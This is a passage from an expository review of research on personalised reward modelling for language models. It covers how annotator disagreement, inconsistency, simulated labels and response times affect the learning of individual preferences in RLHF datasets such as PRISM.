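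Sun and colleagues test how well their transformer adapts to new people from a few example choices. They also let it use response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of this process, evidence for one option or the other builds up at random until it reaches a threshold, and the faster it builds up on average, the stronger the preference. Code a choice as $z=+1$ or $-1$ and let $t$ be the time it takes. With suitable units, the difference in reward is then

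$$\Delta r=\frac{\mathbb E[z]}{2\,\mathbb E[t]} .$$

The real data come from 42 people, who each made 60 to 200 choices between gambles over snack foods. The researchers trained the transformer on most participants' choices and treated a small held-out group as a new type.

| Example choices | Choices only, familiar population | Choices only, held-out people | With response times, familiar population | With response times, held-out people |
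|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6% | 58.1% | 63.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Going from 4 to 16 examples raised accuracy for held-out people by 5 points with choices alone and by 10 points with response times. The experiment has no pooled baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on adapting to each person. The task is also easier because the model receives each participant's own ratings of the foods and only has to learn how that person combines them when facing a gamble. A chatbot's developer has no such ratings of everything a user might care about.

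More answers per person may not help as much as these results suggest. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict individual annotators' opinions of texts. The models did better for annotators who agreed with others, but not significantly better for those who had supplied more training data. This could mean the models neglect unpopular opinions, but careless annotators would produce the same pattern, because they disagree with others and their answers are unpredictable.

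A model can also predict that people will disagree without predicting who will take which side. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of rewards, much like distributional preference learning. Given one contested pair and one on which annotators agreed, such a model identified the contested pair 16 percentage points more often than a standard reward model did. A developer could use it to find prompts where one policy won't please everyone, even if the annotators are anonymous.

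### Real people and simulated answers

The studies above use choices or ratings by real people. Others take prompts and responses from a real data set but simulate the annotators. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the "annotators" in PersonalLLM are ten reward models, and the response each model scores higher counts as its choice. Their disagreements are evidence about reward models, which may differ for reasons unrelated to human taste.

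Experiments that use PRISM don't always use human choices either. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that its method can't use the original data directly because it needs several people's answers to the same prompt. In one experiment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and responses but had GPT-4o choose the response that better expressed a given value. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on these labels with DPO. For traditional values, the trained model beat the original model in 56% of comparisons. The win rate was 81% when they trained instead on four deliberately varied responses that a language model wrote for each prompt.

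Since GPT-4o applied the same preference throughout, the weak result with the original responses can't be due to inconsistent annotators. Most sets of responses didn't offer a choice relevant to that preference. In a separate check, most sets of four responses from language models included no traditional one. Differences between real people's preferences wouldn't show up in such data, so the gains from modelling them may be small partly because of the responses annotators had to choose from.

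### Different tastes or different care

Some disagreement may come from people who want the same thing but answer with different amounts of care. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers express no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In data on the harmfulness of prompts and responses, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

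A small repeat test suggests that people are often inconsistent when they judge chatbot responses too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called a response only slightly better, as expected if taste shocks matter most when people are nearly indifferent.

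This rate limits how accurate any reward model can be. If people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair, they agree with themselves 68% of the time, and a perfect personal model would be right 80% of the time. Their self-agreement would also be 68% if they were certain on 36% of pairs and indifferent on the rest, but a perfect personal model would then be right only 68% of the time. If PRISM's participants were as inconsistent, Raj's pooled accuracy of 64% for unseen people would leave between 4 and 16 points for personal models to gain.

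The single reward with a rationality scale in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* expresses this rival reading. Liu, Lu and Sun let the scale $s$, a person's reliability, depend on her background $u$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(s(u)\;\theta\cdot\Delta\phi\big).$$

The model was fitted to 42,306 real preference pairs from PRISM. Estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English added only 0.01. The method gives two people with the same background the same reliability, even if one answered more carefully.

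The reported confidence intervals for these effects are very narrow, about ±0.006 for the older group. They are calculated as if the 42,306 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from at most 1,500 people, and many share responses. Raj looked for links between six background characteristics and his personal adjustments in the same data, and found only a weak one, between gender and generosity. His adjustments don't measure reliability exactly, but his result is a reason to doubt the precision of the age effect.

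Such a model can mistake a minority taste within an age group for unreliability in the whole group. Suppose 70% of young annotators prefer detailed responses by 2 units and 30% prefer brief ones by 2, while all older annotators prefer detailed ones by 2. Every individual is equally consistent, but the model would estimate that young annotators are about a third as reliable as older ones. Liu, Lu and Sun don't compare their model's accuracy with that of a model without reliability, so their experiments don't show that the reliability term improves predictions.

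Repeating each question once would not settle the matter. Imagine two populations judging one pair:

- In the first, half the people pick response A with probability 0.95 and the other half answer at random.
- In the second, 90% pick A with probability 0.8, and 10% firmly prefer B and pick A with probability 0.05.

People in the first population differ only in how carefully they answer, while the second includes a minority who really prefer B. Yet in both populations, people choose A 72.5% of the time and repeat their previous answer 70.3% of the time. A third round would reveal a difference, because 6.3% of the first population and 9.3% of the second would choose B all three times. To detect it, a study would need several hundred people and enough time between rounds for them to forget their answers.

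It may be cheaper to ask the same people about many pairs. Someone who prefers brief responses will choose them on one prompt after another, whereas a careless annotator's choices will show no such pattern. This works only if several people judge the same pairs and the pairs differ clearly in length. Swapping the order of the responses would catch people who always pick the first one, and a "no preference" button would mean annotators don't have to invent an answer. Response times could also help, because people who struggle to choose between two good responses tend to answer slowly, and people who don't read them probably answer fast.

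Even annotators who disagree consistently may be interpreting the question differently rather than expressing different tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, and EM would sort them into two types with different rewards. If they would agree once the instructions said which meaning to use, the developer needs clearer instructions rather than a second reward model.
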